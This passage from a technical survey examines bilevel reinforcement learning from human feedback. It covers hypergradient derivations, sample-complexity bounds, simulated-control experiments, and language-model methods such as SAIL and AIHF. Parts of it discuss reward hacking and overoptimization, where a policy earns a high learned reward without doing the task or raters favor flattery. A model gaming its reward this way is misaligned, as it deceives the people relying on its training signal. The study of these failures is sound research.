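As the weight $\lambda$ grows, the two policies become almost the same, and the algorithm multiplies a small difference between two noisy averages by a large number. At $\lambda=10$, independent errors in the two averages grow about fourteenfold. In the bound on the squared gradient, the bias is of order $1/\lambda^2$ and the sampling error is of order $\lambda^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples per reward update. Reducing both to a target of $\varepsilon$ takes $\lambda^2$ of about $1/\varepsilon$ and therefore $n$ of about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $1/\varepsilon$ reward updates, the total number of samples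 is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Hypergradients without a Hessian

If the follower's objective includes an entropy bonus, its best policy has a known form, and the response term follows from it directly. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, start from the equations

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r_\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

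where $s'$ is the next situation. Taking logarithms in the first equation and differentiating all three gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\tfrac1\beta\big(\nabla Q^*(s,a)-\nabla V^*(s)\big),\qquad\nabla V^*(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla Q^*(s,a)\big],\qquad\nabla Q^*(s,a)=\nabla r_\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla V^*(s')\big]$$

The last two equations have the same form as those for the ordinary value of a policy, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward, so standard methods for learning values can estimate $\nabla V^*$ and $\nabla Q^*$. The equations have exactly one solution whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so the argument does not assume convexity. The derivative that Thoma and colleagues use for many followers is the same, because their advantage differs from $Q^*-V^*$ only in notation and in how it counts the entropy bonus.

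Yang and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. When the algorithm knows how the environment works, a constant number of follower updates per leader update is enough, because each round starts from the previous round's estimates. A sample-based version needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples.

A neural network usually cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, and then the first equation fails. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use the same formula anyway and bound the resulting error. Their algorithm, Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), trains the policy for $K$ steps and then applies

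$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(z)+\tfrac1\beta\,\ell_\phi(z)\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_h\big(W(s^i_h,a^i_h)-U(s^i_h)\big)\Big]$$

where $W$ and $U$ are learned estimates of $\nabla Q^*$ and $\nabla V^*$. The hypergradient's error depends on how far the network's best policy is from the ideal one, both in its log-probabilities and in how these change with the reward. No quantity in the update has to be multiplied by a growing weight, so order $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough for each of the $1/\varepsilon$ reward updates. The total falls from $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. A tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ then takes about a hundred times as many samples instead of a thousand.

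AHO never computes a Hessian, but its guarantee still depends on one. Saxena and colleagues assume that the follower satisfies the PL condition and that the Hessian is nonsingular at the best policy the algorithm tracks. This assumption is weaker than PARL's because it allows other best policies elsewhere, although the growth condition in their proof sketch is defined for a unique optimum. They also assume that every action's probability stays above a fixed positive number, which is hard to reconcile with language models, since they give most possible texts a minute probability.

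For a language model that treats a response as one action, the formula becomes very simple. With $\bar g(x)$ as the average reward gradient over the policy's responses to a prompt,

$$\nabla F(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(z)+\tfrac1\beta\,\ell_\phi(z)\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_i)-\bar g(x)\big)\Big]$$

This reproduces the response terms of +0.21 and −0.76 in the earlier example with the overrated response C. Developers can estimate it with the gradients they already use to fit the reward model. It is accurate only if the policy is close to its optimum. A weak KL penalty magnifies both the term and its noise.

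### Followers with constraints

Developers may want a policy that maximizes reward while keeping a separate safety cost within a limit. With this constraint, a small change in the reward can make the best policy change abruptly, and the derivative $d\theta^*/d\phi$ may not exist. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) therefore replaces the best response with the policy that a particular training algorithm returns. The leader minimizes its expected loss over the randomness of that algorithm.

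To differentiate this loss, they disguise each reward as a coin toss. If a reward $r$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, the follower receives $2R$ with probability $\tfrac12+r/(4R)$ and $-2R$ otherwise. With $R=1$, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%, which still averages 0.5. Safety costs get the same treatment. The leader's parameters $\phi$ now influence training only through the odds of the coin tosses $B_j$, so the log-derivative trick applies to the whole training run:

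$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\phi,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi F(\phi,\theta)+\big(F(\phi,\theta)-c\big)\sum_j\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(B_j)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy that training returns, and $c$ is any constant that doesn't depend on the coin tosses. The method needs no PL condition and no derivative of the follower's updates, but it does require that some policy satisfies the constraints by a positive margin.

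The sum runs over every reward and cost that the follower received during training, so a single estimate can be very noisy. If both levels have the same accuracy target $\varepsilon$, the total number of samples is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the target multiplies the bound by 256.

### Rates and assumptions

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors. Except in the last row, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the leader's average squared gradient.

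| Work | Setting | Main conditions on the follower | Gradients | Leader updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Parameterized policies | PL, unique optimum, nonsingular Hessian | Exact, including second derivatives | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Not counted |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite | No convexity | Exact, first derivatives only | $\lambda\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Not counted |
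| Thoma and colleagues | Finite | Entropy bonus | Sampled | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Not counted |
| Yang and colleagues | Finite | Entropy bonus | Sampled | $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous | PL for the return combined with the leader's loss | Sampled | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous | PL, nonsingular Hessian at the tracked optimum | Sampled | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
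| Saxena and Aggarwal | Continuous, with constraints | Constraints satisfiable with a margin | Sampled | – | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |

The rates describe how much more work an algorithm needs to meet a stricter target, but they omit constants that may be enormous. The bounds of Gaur et al. and Saxena et al. also include an error that remains however many samples the algorithm uses, because neural networks estimate the policy's values imperfectly. For AHO, the mismatch between the network and the ideal policy adds to this error.

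### What a stationary point promises

All these theorems concern the leader's gradient. If the gradient's average squared size over a run is small, at least one reward model in that run was nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to it would hardly alter the leader's loss. That reward model may be at a minimum, at a saddle point or on a long plateau.

The example with response C contains a plateau of this kind. Once C, the worthless response, has a score of 8, descent on PARL's objective raises the score further. By the time it reaches 14, C makes up 99.96% of the policy's output, and the squared gradient over all three scores is about 0.00007. A run with a target of $\varepsilon=0.0001$ would therefore satisfy the theorem's guarantee, even though the policy would be useless to people.

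Even a method guaranteed to reach the global minimum could serve people worse than ordinary retraining, as happened in the earlier example with good and bad responses.

### The cost for a language model

A policy with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill 2 million terabytes at two bytes each. Software can multiply this matrix by a vector without storing it, with a few times the compute of an ordinary gradient, but solving for the inverse takes many such products. A Nyström approximation with 20 columns would need 40 gigabytes for the columns alone.

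First-order methods need less memory. A common setup with the Adam optimizer uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. If the policy, reward model and reference policy have a billion parameters each, the policy stage of the sequential pipeline takes about 20 gigabytes, because only the policy is trained. Training the reward model at the same time raises this to 34, and adding the second policy used by Gaur and colleagues raises it to 50. These figures exclude the memory for processing text and for any additional value networks. AHO's general form would need far more memory, since $W$ and $U$ have one component for every parameter of the reward model. The one-action formula avoids these two networks.

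The follower's updates are likely to be a bigger practical problem than memory. With the schedule in A-PARL's proof, 1,000 reward updates require 500,500 policy updates. In the later analyses, the number of policy updates needed per reward update grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. If each policy update closed a tenth of the remaining gap to the best response, shrinking the gap a thousandfold would take 66 updates. At 512 responses of 500 tokens per update, the policy would generate about 17 million tokens for each change to the reward model, and 17 billion over 1,000 changes. Starting from the previous policy reduces the number of updates needed if the reward model changes slowly.

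People also have to label the comparisons. With 256 new pairs for each reward update, 1,000 updates need 256,000 labels. The penalty method of Gaur and colleagues needs many more, because its second policy follows the gradient of the leader's loss, which depends on how people judge that policy's current outputs. With 66 policy updates per reward update and 256 pairs for each policy update, this would add about 17 million labels. A learned preference model could supply them, but the leader would then be fitting its reward model to the preference model's errors as well as to people's judgements.

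## What did experiments in simulated control find?

Simulated robots and video games have a built-in reward, such as forward speed or points scored. Researchers can hide this reward from the learner and still use it to measure true utility at any point in training, so overoptimization is easier to detect here than in language models. They also use the hidden reward to replace human judgments with a scripted teacher, which compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the one with the higher total reward.

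Most of the bilevel studies compare their method with a form of iterated RLHF, such as DRLHF (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) or PEBBLE (2021). PEBBLE adds exploration before the first labels arrive and learns from old experience as well as new. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), PEBBLE's designers wanted it to need fewer simulator steps and fewer labels. Both methods already retrain on new labels, so a bilevel method must add something beyond retraining to beat them.

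### Robots

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on three tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot must move forward without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm must open a door or press a button whose position changes at random. They made their teacher more like a person by having it sometimes make mistakes or judge short-sightedly. They compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, with PEBBLE combined with SURF (which adds altered clips and machine-made labels), and with an oracle agent that learned from the true reward.

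Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL's true return approached the oracle's sooner than either baseline's did. Chakraborty and colleagues report that A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. If "samples" means simulator steps, as their learning curves suggest, a task that took a baseline a million steps could take A-PARL as few as 370,000. The researchers used the same hyperparameters for every method but do not state how many labels each received. They also limited SURF's extra data to keep the comparison fair, and acknowledge that more could improve SURF significantly.

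Chakraborty and colleagues then checked whether A-PARL's quick rise came from reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing the task. After 500,000 steps, A-PARL's arm opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. This is reasonable evidence that A-PARL had learned the task, but it doesn't show that PEBBLE had hacked its reward, because PEBBLE's policy may have learned too little. They do not report whether PEBBLE's reward model gave the stuck arm a high score, which we would need to know to tell the difference.

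### Games

Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method, PBRL, on the Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider and MsPacman. The teacher compared clips of 25 time steps. Training began with 576 labelled pairs and added 16 for each pass of reward training, and the reward model learned from the latest 3,000. On Seaquest, PBRL and DRLHF ended at similar scores, though DRLHF was less stable during training. On the other two games, PBRL scored higher than DRLHF and came close to the scores of an agent trained on the true reward. Shen and colleagues present these results as curves and don't say how many times they repeated each run.

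Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, testing their method, SoBiRL, against DRLHF, PBRL and HPGD (Thoma and colleagues' method) on three Atari games and three simulated robots. Each method could use up to 3,000 labelled pairs and trained its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC). The last column shows SAC trained on the true reward. All figures are average true returns over five seeds.

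| Task | Simulator steps | DRLHF | PBRL | HPGD | SoBiRL | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4 million | 6,125 | 6,798 | 7,504 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 1 million | 562 | 651 | 728 | 747 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 1 million | 484 | 554 | 602 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 3,467 | 4,023 | 3,976 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,488 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
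| Hopper | 500,000 | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,803 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL beat DRLHF on every task, by 15% to 38%. Its lead was much larger than the variation between seeds on Seaquest, SpaceInvaders and Walker2d, but on Hopper it led by 357 while DRLHF's return varied by ±457. The other two bilevel methods also beat DRLHF in 11 of 12 comparisons. These results are the best evidence from simulated control that bilevel methods outperform iterated RLHF.

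Yang and colleagues overstate the results in two places. They say SoBiRL performs on a par with SAC trained on the true reward, but on five of the six tasks it reached only 66% to 86% of SAC's return. They also say it achieves higher returns than competing methods, although HPGD did slightly better on SpaceInvaders.

### A reward model that barely predicts preferences

On BeamRider, DRLHF's reward model predicted the teacher's preferences about 85% of the time. SoBiRL's reward model was right only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but the policy trained with it scored 38% higher than DRLHF's.

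Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two parts of the hypergradient. They say the fitting term uses the labels to align the reward model, while the response term explores rewards that lead to a better policy. But the response term only lowers the prediction loss and provides no separate information about the game score. It may have helped in some other way, such as by keeping the policy's behaviour varied, but the experiment doesn't test this.

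The low accuracy is also a problem for the bilevel account, because the leader's objective in this test is to predict preferences. The teacher made no random errors, so a perfect reward model would have predicted every label, apart from those for clips with equal scores. SoBiRL's high return is therefore hard to attribute to a good solution of the bilevel problem. The result does fit Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model works for training a policy.

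### What the code computes

None of these programs follows the exact hypergradient. Chakraborty and colleagues say they used "first-order approximate algorithms" but don't specify which. The choice matters because the response term in PARL's gradient contains an inverse Hessian multiplied by a matrix of mixed derivatives. A program could replace the Hessian with something simpler and keep a rough version of the term. If it dropped all second derivatives, the response term would disappear, leaving only the fitting term, which iterated RLHF already has.

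The full Hessian is impractical even for these small networks. Saxena and colleagues estimate that it would have about 7 trillion entries for a policy network with two layers of 1,024 units, the same layer width that Chakraborty and colleagues used for Walker.

SoBiRL needs no Hessian, but its practical version shortens the response term to a single step. The exact term includes the effect of a change in the reward model on all the rewards that follow an action. The practical version includes only the effect on the immediate reward, minus the average effect across actions drawn from the policy. This would be exact for a language model whose whole response counts as one action, but in a game an action can affect rewards many steps later. The formula also requires labelled pairs from the current policy, whereas the practical version estimates the term from stored pairs, many of which come from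 earlier policies.

In PBRL, the anticipatory part is a small extra term in the policy's training, which pulls the policy towards behaviour that lowers the leader's loss. Shen and colleagues gave this term an initial weight of 0.001 and reduced it during training. They found training "very sensitive" to the weight and generally chose a value at which the leader's loss converged stably. With a weight of zero, the policy would only maximize the learned reward, as in DRLHF. They do not report a series of runs with different weights, including zero, which would have shown how much the term contributes.

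### Labels and fresh data

A fair test would give both methods the same number of labels and choose the clips the same way. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels. For PBRL, the total is hard to reconstruct because each round of reward training added labels, and Shen and colleagues report training the reward model every 300 policy updates in one place and every 500 in another.

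Gaur and colleagues compared a bilevel method with PEBBLE, using the same network architectures, learning rates, exploration phase and frequency of reward training for both. For both methods, they collected labels on pairs where several reward models disagreed, with a budget of 100 labels for Walker and 1,000 for Door Open. The bilevel method they tested solves a simplified version of the objective, so the comparison tests only that version.

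Methods given the same number of labels may still learn from clips of different ages. *PB$^2$* (2025), a study of how to choose comparisons, classifies PEBBLE as a method that samples from the policy's history. PARL's formula requires clips from the current policy. If A-PARL's code followed that requirement, some of its advantage over PEBBLE may have come from newer clips rather than from anticipation.

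QPA shows that choosing different clips can help without a bilevel formulation. Comparisons that look informative may have little to do with what the current policy needs to learn, so QPA asks about clips close to that policy's behaviour. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that this improved the use of both simulator steps and labels. Proximal Policy Exploration, from 2025, also encourages the policy to explore nearby behaviour that the data cover poorly. *PB$^2$* uses QPA, PEBBLE and two other methods as baselines, and averages its robot results over ten seeds. None of the bilevel studies described here compares its method with QPA, so they do not show whether anticipation helps further when the comparisons are already well chosen.

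### A bilevel method against a bilevel method

In the newest of these control studies, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared AHO, their Hessian-free bilevel method, with the bilevel penalty method of Gaur and colleagues. The tasks were walker-walk and cheetah-run, with 500 labelled pairs, 500,000 simulator steps and five seeds. AHO reached higher true returns on both tasks, which Saxena and colleagues take as support for their theory that it needs fewer samples. They did not compare AHO with PEBBLE or any other form of iterated RLHF.

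Their settings suggest that the response term contributed little. AHO divides this term by a temperature, which they set to 100. In the theory, the policy's objective uses the same temperature. But the reward networks limit each reward to between −1 and 1, so a policy trained at a temperature of 100 would stay close to random. The program therefore probably applies this value only to the hypergradient. Each round of reward training also stopped once the reward model reached 97% accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly fit its labels in the ordinary way. AHO may have done better because its response term disturbed this fit less than the penalty method did. A run without the term would test this explanation.

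None of these comparisons includes STA-RLHF, the method of Makar-Limanov and colleagues in which the policy leads, so they don't show whether the choice of leading model matters in control tasks.

The clearest test of anticipation involves no preferences. Shen and colleagues generated ten random games between a leader and a follower, with 100 situations and five actions for each player. Some leaders treated the follower's behaviour as fixed when they updated their policy, while others used PBRL to anticipate the follower's response. The follower ended up playing its best response to both kinds of leader, but the leaders that anticipated it earned more. The test measured the leader's reward, which was also the leader's objective, so anticipation helped directly with what was measured. In the preference experiments, the leader's objective is instead to predict labels.

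### Faster learning or less overoptimization

The experiments mostly show that bilevel methods reach a higher true return than baselines after the same number of simulator steps. Faster learning would produce this result even if neither method overoptimized. To show that anticipation reduces overoptimization, a study would have to find a baseline whose learned reward keeps rising while its true return stalls or falls, and then show that the bilevel method narrows this gap.

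Chakraborty, Shen, Yang, Saxena and their colleagues all report true returns over training, but none of them plots the learned reward alongside. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the gap between PEBBLE and the oracle to misalignment, but an agent that learns its reward from labels would lag behind one given the true reward from the start, even if its reward model eventually became perfect. The instability of DRLHF on Seaquest could reflect overoptimization or ordinary noise in reinforcement learning.

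The way some studies report returns could also hide a late decline. Overoptimization tends to appear late, after the policy has moved towards the reward model's errors. Shen and colleagues report that PBRL reached a higher best episode return than DRLHF, but the best return stays the same even if the policy later gets worse. Yang and colleagues say their runs lasted 4 million steps, but their table gives results at 1 million steps or earlier for every task except BeamRider.

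On Hopper, all four methods with learned rewards had higher returns after 500,000 steps than SAC with the true reward. No reward model can be more faithful to the true reward than the true reward itself, so the learned rewards must have been easier to learn from. A reward model that beats another could also be easier to learn from without being more faithful, so a high return is weak evidence of a faithful reward model.

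Even a study that plotted both the learned and true rewards would cover only some causes of overoptimization. The scripted teacher judges clips by the true reward, and its mistakes are mostly random. The reward model can therefore go wrong because it has seen too few clips, or the wrong ones, but not because the teacher consistently prefers something worthless. People comparing a chatbot's answers may consistently favor flattery or length, and experiments with a scripted teacher of this kind can't show whether a bilevel method helps with that.

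## Can the two levels be folded into one loss for language models?

The bilevel methods for control tasks had to approximate how the policy responds to a new reward model. For a language model trained with a KL penalty, that response has an exact formula, and solving it for the reward removes the inner optimization. Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) does this for the sequential pipeline, and SAIL does it for the bilevel problem.

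### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

In the closed form, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, so the term with $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, cancels. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ therefore has an implicit reward, which developers can put straight into the reward model's loss:

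$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. $\beta$ now determines how far the policy's probabilities must move to match a preference. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, the reward gap is 1. Training then has to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

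Like the sequential pipeline, ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, developers draw fresh pairs from the current policy, collect labels for them and continue training on the same loss. This corresponds to iterated RLHF with very frequent refits.

### The term that online DPO lacks

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from PARL's problem with a KL penalty added. Each reward has one optimal policy, and each policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so choosing a reward amounts to choosing a policy. Substituting $\hat r_\theta$ leaves one level:

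$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta,\;\text{labels}}\big[\ell_\theta\big],\qquad \ell_\theta=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The policy appears both in the loss and in the distribution of responses. The product rule and the log-derivative trick give

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big]}_{\text{online DPO}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{sampling term}}$$

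Online DPO follows only the first part. The sampling term is PARL's response term in another form. Substituting $\hat r_\theta$ into the one-action formula for AHO gives this expression, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero and $\beta$ cancels. The SAIL paper prints the gradient for $y_w$ twice, but the second should be for $y_l$. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the correct version and extends the reduction from pairs to ranked lists, where the sampling term has one gradient for each response.

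Ding and colleagues argue that the sampling term leads the policy to produce pairs that are as diverse as possible, which helps it explore. But very different responses are also easy to rank, and SAIL, like PARL, gives the policy an incentive to make labels predictable. In the earlier example with good and bad responses, SAIL's objective therefore favours a policy that produces fewer good responses than online DPO would.

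The same reversal can occur in SAIL with response C, the worthless answer that the reward model overrates. When C makes up 87% of the output, the sampling term at full weight makes C even more common. Ding and colleagues gave the extra terms a weight of only 0.2 or 0.3 in their experiments. In this example, training would still reduce C at a weight of 0.2, but not at 0.3.

### Labels from the policy itself

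Fresh responses need labels. Ding and colleagues let the policy supply some of them, using the preference that its implicit reward predicts:

$$p_\theta(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

The labels now depend on $\theta$ too, which adds a third term to the gradient. To see what it does, take a pair with an implicit reward gap of $g$ and labels entirely from the policy. The ordinary DPO gradient averages zero, because the labels match the policy's predictions exactly. The expected loss is the entropy of the predicted label, and a descent step on it changes the gap in proportion to

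$$\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,g$$

This has the same sign as $g$, so the policy becomes more confident in whichever response it already favours, rightly or wrongly. The human comparisons that remain in training have to limit this effect.

SAIL has three variants, named after the sources of their prompts, responses and preferences (D for dataset, P for policy, R for reward model). Ding and colleagues first tested them on Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. These are the best results for each variant, relative to ordinary DPO:

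| Variant | Responses | Labels | Extra gradient terms | Gain in win rate | Gain in reward-model score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | Policy | Label term | 3.9% | 0.5 | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | Sampling and label terms | 11.6% | 3.6 | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | Sampling term | 11.4% | 6.3 | 189% |

DDP widened the implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected responses far more than the other two, yet improved the win rate least. The entropy calculation predicts this. DPR took almost three times as long as DPO, although Ding and colleagues describe the computational overhead as minimal. They also limited the share of data from the new sources to reduce computation. The best runs of DPP and DPR took 30% of their data from these sources, so most of their training was still ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

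The second test used larger models and UltraFeedback:

| Method | Phi-3 (3.8B): win rate | Phi-3: reward-model score | Llama-3 (8B): win rate | Llama-3: reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3% | 1,508 | 34.0% | 1,434 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 1,637 | 39.1% | 1,685 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 1,473 | 36.4% | 1,675 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 2,090 | 50.4% | 2,051 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 2,495 | 47.2% | 2,587 |

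DPR and DPP, the two variants with fresh responses, clearly beat DPO. DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3, although Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants outperform DPO. DPR got the highest scores from the reward model that supplied its labels, but DPP had a higher win rate with both Llama-3 and Phi-3, which could be a mild case of overoptimization. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades, DPR did better than DPP with Llama-3 and worse with Phi-3.

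We can't tell from these tables how much of the gain comes from anticipation, because DPP and DPR have both fresh responses and a sampling term, while the DPO baseline has neither. Comparing them with online DPO that uses the same share of fresh responses and the same source of labels would isolate the effect of the sampling term. Ding and colleagues left iterated DPO out of their main baselines because of the resources it required.

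### SAIL's successors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, add a second penalty to SAIL:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This term penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the reference policy's usual answers. Apart from a constant, it equals a fine-tuning loss on those answers, and some pessimistic methods derive a similar term differently. Wu and colleagues call the result SAIL-RevKL.

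They justify the penalty by the shape of SAIL's objective. For log-linear policies, in which only a final layer changes, they prove that SAIL's loss is strongly convex if the parameters stay close enough to their starting point. This region is so small that the policy's predicted preferences inside it can't be more lopsided than about 59 to 41.

Even this guarantee fails in a simple case. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, people prefer the good one 95% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The second derivative of SAIL's loss at the starting point is then −0.085, but strong convexity requires it to be positive. The remedy still works, because the new penalty adds positive curvature throughout a bounded region and a large enough $\gamma$ outweighs any negative curvature there. But a large $\gamma$ also keeps the policy near the reference.

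Wu and colleagues then calculate that the algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon$ samples, apart from a logarithmic factor, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the penalized objective. Their bound shrinks with further training only if the largest curvature is less than about 1.6 times the smallest, which is very unlikely for a language model. The algorithm may well converge without this condition, since standard results for strongly convex problems don't need it.

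Their experiments also give a second look at plain SAIL. GPT-4 again compared the answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Each cell shows the percentage of wins, then losses:

| Data and model | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen (0.5B) | 26 / 60 | 29 / 71 | 43 / 51 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen (0.5B) | 0 / 93 | 1 / 91 | 3 / 79 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11 / 74 | 15 / 25 | 30 / 30 |
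| UltraFeedback, Llama-3 (8B) | 22 / 54 | 23 / 48 | 34 / 37 |

With Llama-3, SAIL's win rate was one point above DPO's here, compared with 11 points for DPP in the original paper. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SAIL won slightly more often than DPO but also lost more often. Its only large advantage was on Phi-3, where most of DPO's losses became ties. SAIL-RevKL won most often in every row, although on Phi-3 it lost more often than plain SAIL and had a slightly lower average score. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer, as in their theory, SAIL-RevKL again won more often than SAIL on all three models.

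They also ran PEBBLE, the form of iterated RLHF used as a baseline for A-PARL, on four simulated control tasks. SAIL-RevKL beat PEBBLE by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect. On two tasks, SAIL-RevKL beat plain SAIL by more than it beat PEBBLE, so plain SAIL may have done no better than PEBBLE there.

What if the labels are systematically wrong? Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let an adversary shift the probability of each label by up to $\rho$. Reversing a label changes the loss by the implicit reward gap, so the worst case is SAIL's loss plus $\rho$ times the average absolute gap:

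$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

They tested this on a small policy that chose among 12 responses. With $\rho=0.075$, the worst-case loss fell from 0.6960 to 0.6932, while the loss under correct labels rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931. Both final losses are close to $\log 2 \approx 0.6931$, the loss of a policy identical to the reference. The average gap between log-probability ratios, which is zero at the reference, was only 0.0025. In this test, the method reduced the worst-case loss by keeping the policy close to the reference, so the policy learned almost nothing.

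### Fitting one reward to demonstrations and preferences

SAIL needs a judgement of the policy's own outputs, whether from people, a reward model or the policy. AIHF, short for "Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback", makes the reward model anticipate the policy without one. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote or selected as examples. The sequential pipeline uses them only to produce the reference policy. AIHF also uses them to train the reward model:

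$$\max_\phi\;w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathcal{L}(\phi;\mathcal{D})\qquad\text{where}\qquad\pi^*_\phi=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\phi)$$

The second term is the usual loss on a fixed set of comparisons. The first is high if the policy optimal for the reward model would probably have given the demonstrated answers. Differentiating the closed form gives its gradient:

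$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi^*_\phi\big]=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demos}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The reward model therefore learns to raise the scores of demonstrations and lower those of the policy's own responses until the two balance. The algorithm alternates between the models:

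1. Improve the policy on the current reward model, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, a response from the policy and a comparison from the dataset.
3. Take one step on the reward model that raises the demonstration's score relative to the policy's response, and the winner's relative to the loser's, then return to the first step.

Li, Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over $K$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Like the earlier theorems, this result guarantees only a nearly stationary point.

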